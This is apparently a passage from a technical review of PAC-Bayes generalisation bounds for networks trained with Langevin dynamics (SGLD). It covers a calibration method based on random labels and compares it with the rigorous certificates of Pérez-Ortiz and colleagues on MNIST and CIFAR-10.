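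Harel and colleagues' theorem limits how well a run can fit random labels, although they did not train on any. At β = 0.03n and an initial loss of 0.69, it implies an average training error of at least about 40% on random two-class labels. With true labels, the training errors at the same temperature were between 4% and 11%, so the training error alone distinguishes true labels from random ones. The limit on fitting random labels disappears at about β = n, as the PAC-Bayes section explained.

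Noise improved the test error on a synthetic task in which each input was a list of 70 bits and the label was the parity of three of them. Networks overfitted when β was at least n² and generalised better at values such as 1.5n to 12n. Most of this benefit occurs at values of β for which the bound is too loose to be useful. With an initial loss of 0.69, the simple bound falls below 0.5 only when β is below about 0.72n, and even the sharper theorem requires β below n.

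### Bounds from several temperatures

Maurer and colleagues trained with much weaker noise, up to β = 8n, where a bound based only on the initial loss is vacuous. Their method uses the area under the curve of training loss against β, as in the PAC-Bayes section, so it needs runs at several values of β. The main experiments used 8,000 training examples and values of β doubling from 500 to 64,000. MNIST was again a two-class problem, and the CIFAR-10 networks distinguished animals from vehicles.

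| Dataset and network | Test error, SGD | Test error, SGLD at β = 64,000 | Calibrated bound at β = 64,000 | Calibrated bound at β = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers | 3.6% | 5.0% | 8.6% | 17.7% |
| MNIST, three hidden layers | 3.6% | 5.5% | 13.1% | 23.5% |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 (convolutional) | 3.1% | 3.2% | 3.8% | 8.9% |
| CIFAR-10, two hidden layers | 14.2% | 17.2% | 22.7% | 29.1% |
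| CIFAR-10, three hidden layers | 14.2% | 17.8% | 28.1% | 36.4% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 (convolutional) | 9.3% | 9.0% | 20.3% | 23.3% |

Accuracy with this noise is competitive with that of SGD on the same data. The noise lowers accuracy by one to four percentage points for the fully connected networks and makes almost no difference for the convolutional ones. Ranking the three networks for each dataset by the bound at β = 1,000 also gives the same order as ranking them by test error at β = 64,000, so a user could compare architectures with a few high-temperature (low-β) runs.

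The SGD test errors are below the bounds at β = 64,000 in all six cases. Maurer and colleagues suggest that guarantees at very low temperatures may transfer to SGD, since SGD is the limit of SGLD as the temperature goes to zero. They call this evidence preliminary, and no theorem shows that the guarantees transfer.

### Calibration on random labels

The measured areas do not give rigorous bounds, because the known limits on SGLD's error are too weak at the step sizes in these experiments, 0.005 and 0.01. Maurer and colleagues therefore adjust the areas as follows:

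1. Train at every temperature on the true labels. Continue each run until a slow moving average of its training loss stops falling, and use a second moving average as the loss at that temperature.
2. Calculate the area A under the curve, less the final loss times β. This is the estimate of the divergence between the final weights and the prior.
3. Repeat both steps with random labels, using the same networks and settings, to obtain an area A′.
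4. Find the smallest factor r for which the PAC-Bayes bound computed from rA′ is at least 50% at every temperature. The true error on random two-class labels is exactly 50%, so this is the smallest factor that makes the bound correct.
5. Use rA in the bound for the true labels.

The method uses no test data. It assumes that SGLD distorts both areas in the same proportion, so that

(divergence with true labels) / (divergence with random labels) = A/A′

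The assumption is plausible, since both runs have the same inputs, network and noise, but the argument has another gap. The PAC-Bayes theorem implies that a run that fits random labels must have at least a certain divergence from the prior, but the actual divergence may be larger. Step 4 chooses the smallest factor that makes the bound correct, which in effect sets the divergence to that minimum. Maurer and colleagues state that rA′ is large enough if the theorem is tight. If the theorem is loose for random labels, the calibrated bound for true labels can be too low.

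The calibration factor was below 1 in every reported experiment, so calibration always tightened the bound. For the networks with two hidden layers, the factor was 0.77 on MNIST and 0.89 on CIFAR-10. For LeNet-5 it was only 0.08, so the calculation discards 92% of the measured area. The resulting LeNet-5 bound of 3.8% is close to the test error of 3.2%, but without calibration the same area could give a bound as high as 37%.

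LeNet-5 is also where the calibration is least justified. With about 100,000 weights, it fitted the random labels relatively poorly. When the training error on random labels is closer to 50%, a smaller divergence is enough to explain the gap, so the factor r can be smaller. But a poor fit does not show that the actual divergence was small.

Maurer and colleagues offer a theoretical argument for their assumption, using Bayesian linear regression. In that model, the divergence and the area each have a part that depends on the labels and stays constant as β grows, and a part that does not depend on the labels and grows logarithmically. The second part is the same for true and random labels and comes to dominate, so both ratios in the assumption tend to 1 and agree in the limit. At that point the method could no longer distinguish true labels from random ones. The limit is therefore little evidence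 for the assumption in networks whose areas differ greatly.

Repeating the main experiments with ten random seeds gave factors of 0.75 ± 0.02 for MNIST and 0.84 ± 0.02 for CIFAR-10. The calibration is therefore reproducible, though the factors could still be too small.

The calibrated bound passes the random-label test by construction, because step 4 chooses r to keep the bound at 50% or more. The independent evidence comes from the true labels, where the bound exceeded the test error in every case Maurer and colleagues tried, including different losses, full-gradient training and the SVHN data. The uncalibrated areas also provide evidence that doesn't depend on the choice of r. They differ because the training loss fell much faster as β increased on true labels than on random ones.

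### Ten classes and rigorous certificates

Maurer and colleagues applied the method to all ten classes of the full MNIST dataset to compare its results with the certificates in *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2021). Instead of running SGLD, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues train a Gaussian distribution over weights, with a mean and a variance for each weight. Most of their training objectives come directly from PAC-Bayes bounds. The KL divergence between the trained Gaussian and a Gaussian prior has an exact formula, so the certificate needs no assumption about convergence.

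The table shows two of their four objectives, both with a prior that does not depend on the data. The other two gave certificates between these values.

| Network | Method | Training error | Test error | Bound on the true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Certificate, quadratic PAC-Bayes objective | 9.5% | 9.2% | 31.6% |
| Fully connected | Certificate, Bayes-by-Backprop objective | 2.4% | 2.9% | 55.2% |
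| Fully connected | Langevin training, area method | 1.2% | 3.4% | 24.7% |
| Convolutional | Certificate, quadratic PAC-Bayes objective | 5.4% | 5.1% | 21.7% |
| Convolutional | Certificate, Bayes-by-Backprop objective | 1.2% | 1.5% | 36.5% |
| Convolutional | Langevin training, area method | 0.3% | 1.8% | 20.3% |

The area method gives the lowest bound for each architecture, and its networks are nearly as accurate as the best certified ones. For the fully connected network, its bound is 24.7%, compared with 55.2% for a certificate at a similar test error. The quadratic objective gives certificates closer to the area bounds, but its networks have almost three times the test error.

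Still, the 24.7% bound is about seven times the test error of 3.4%. Under the sharper PAC-Bayes theorem with n = 60,000, it corresponds to a divergence of about 14,000 nats, or 0.23 nats per example. Memorising random labels would require about ten times as much, 2.3 nats per example, which is why the bound is well below the 90% error of guessing.

The area method's lower bounds have weaker support than the certificates of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, which hold with their stated probability. If the area method underestimates the divergence, its stated confidence level no longer applies. It has the advantage of keeping the ordinary training loss, but a calibrated bound for one network needs one series of runs on the true labels and another on random labels.
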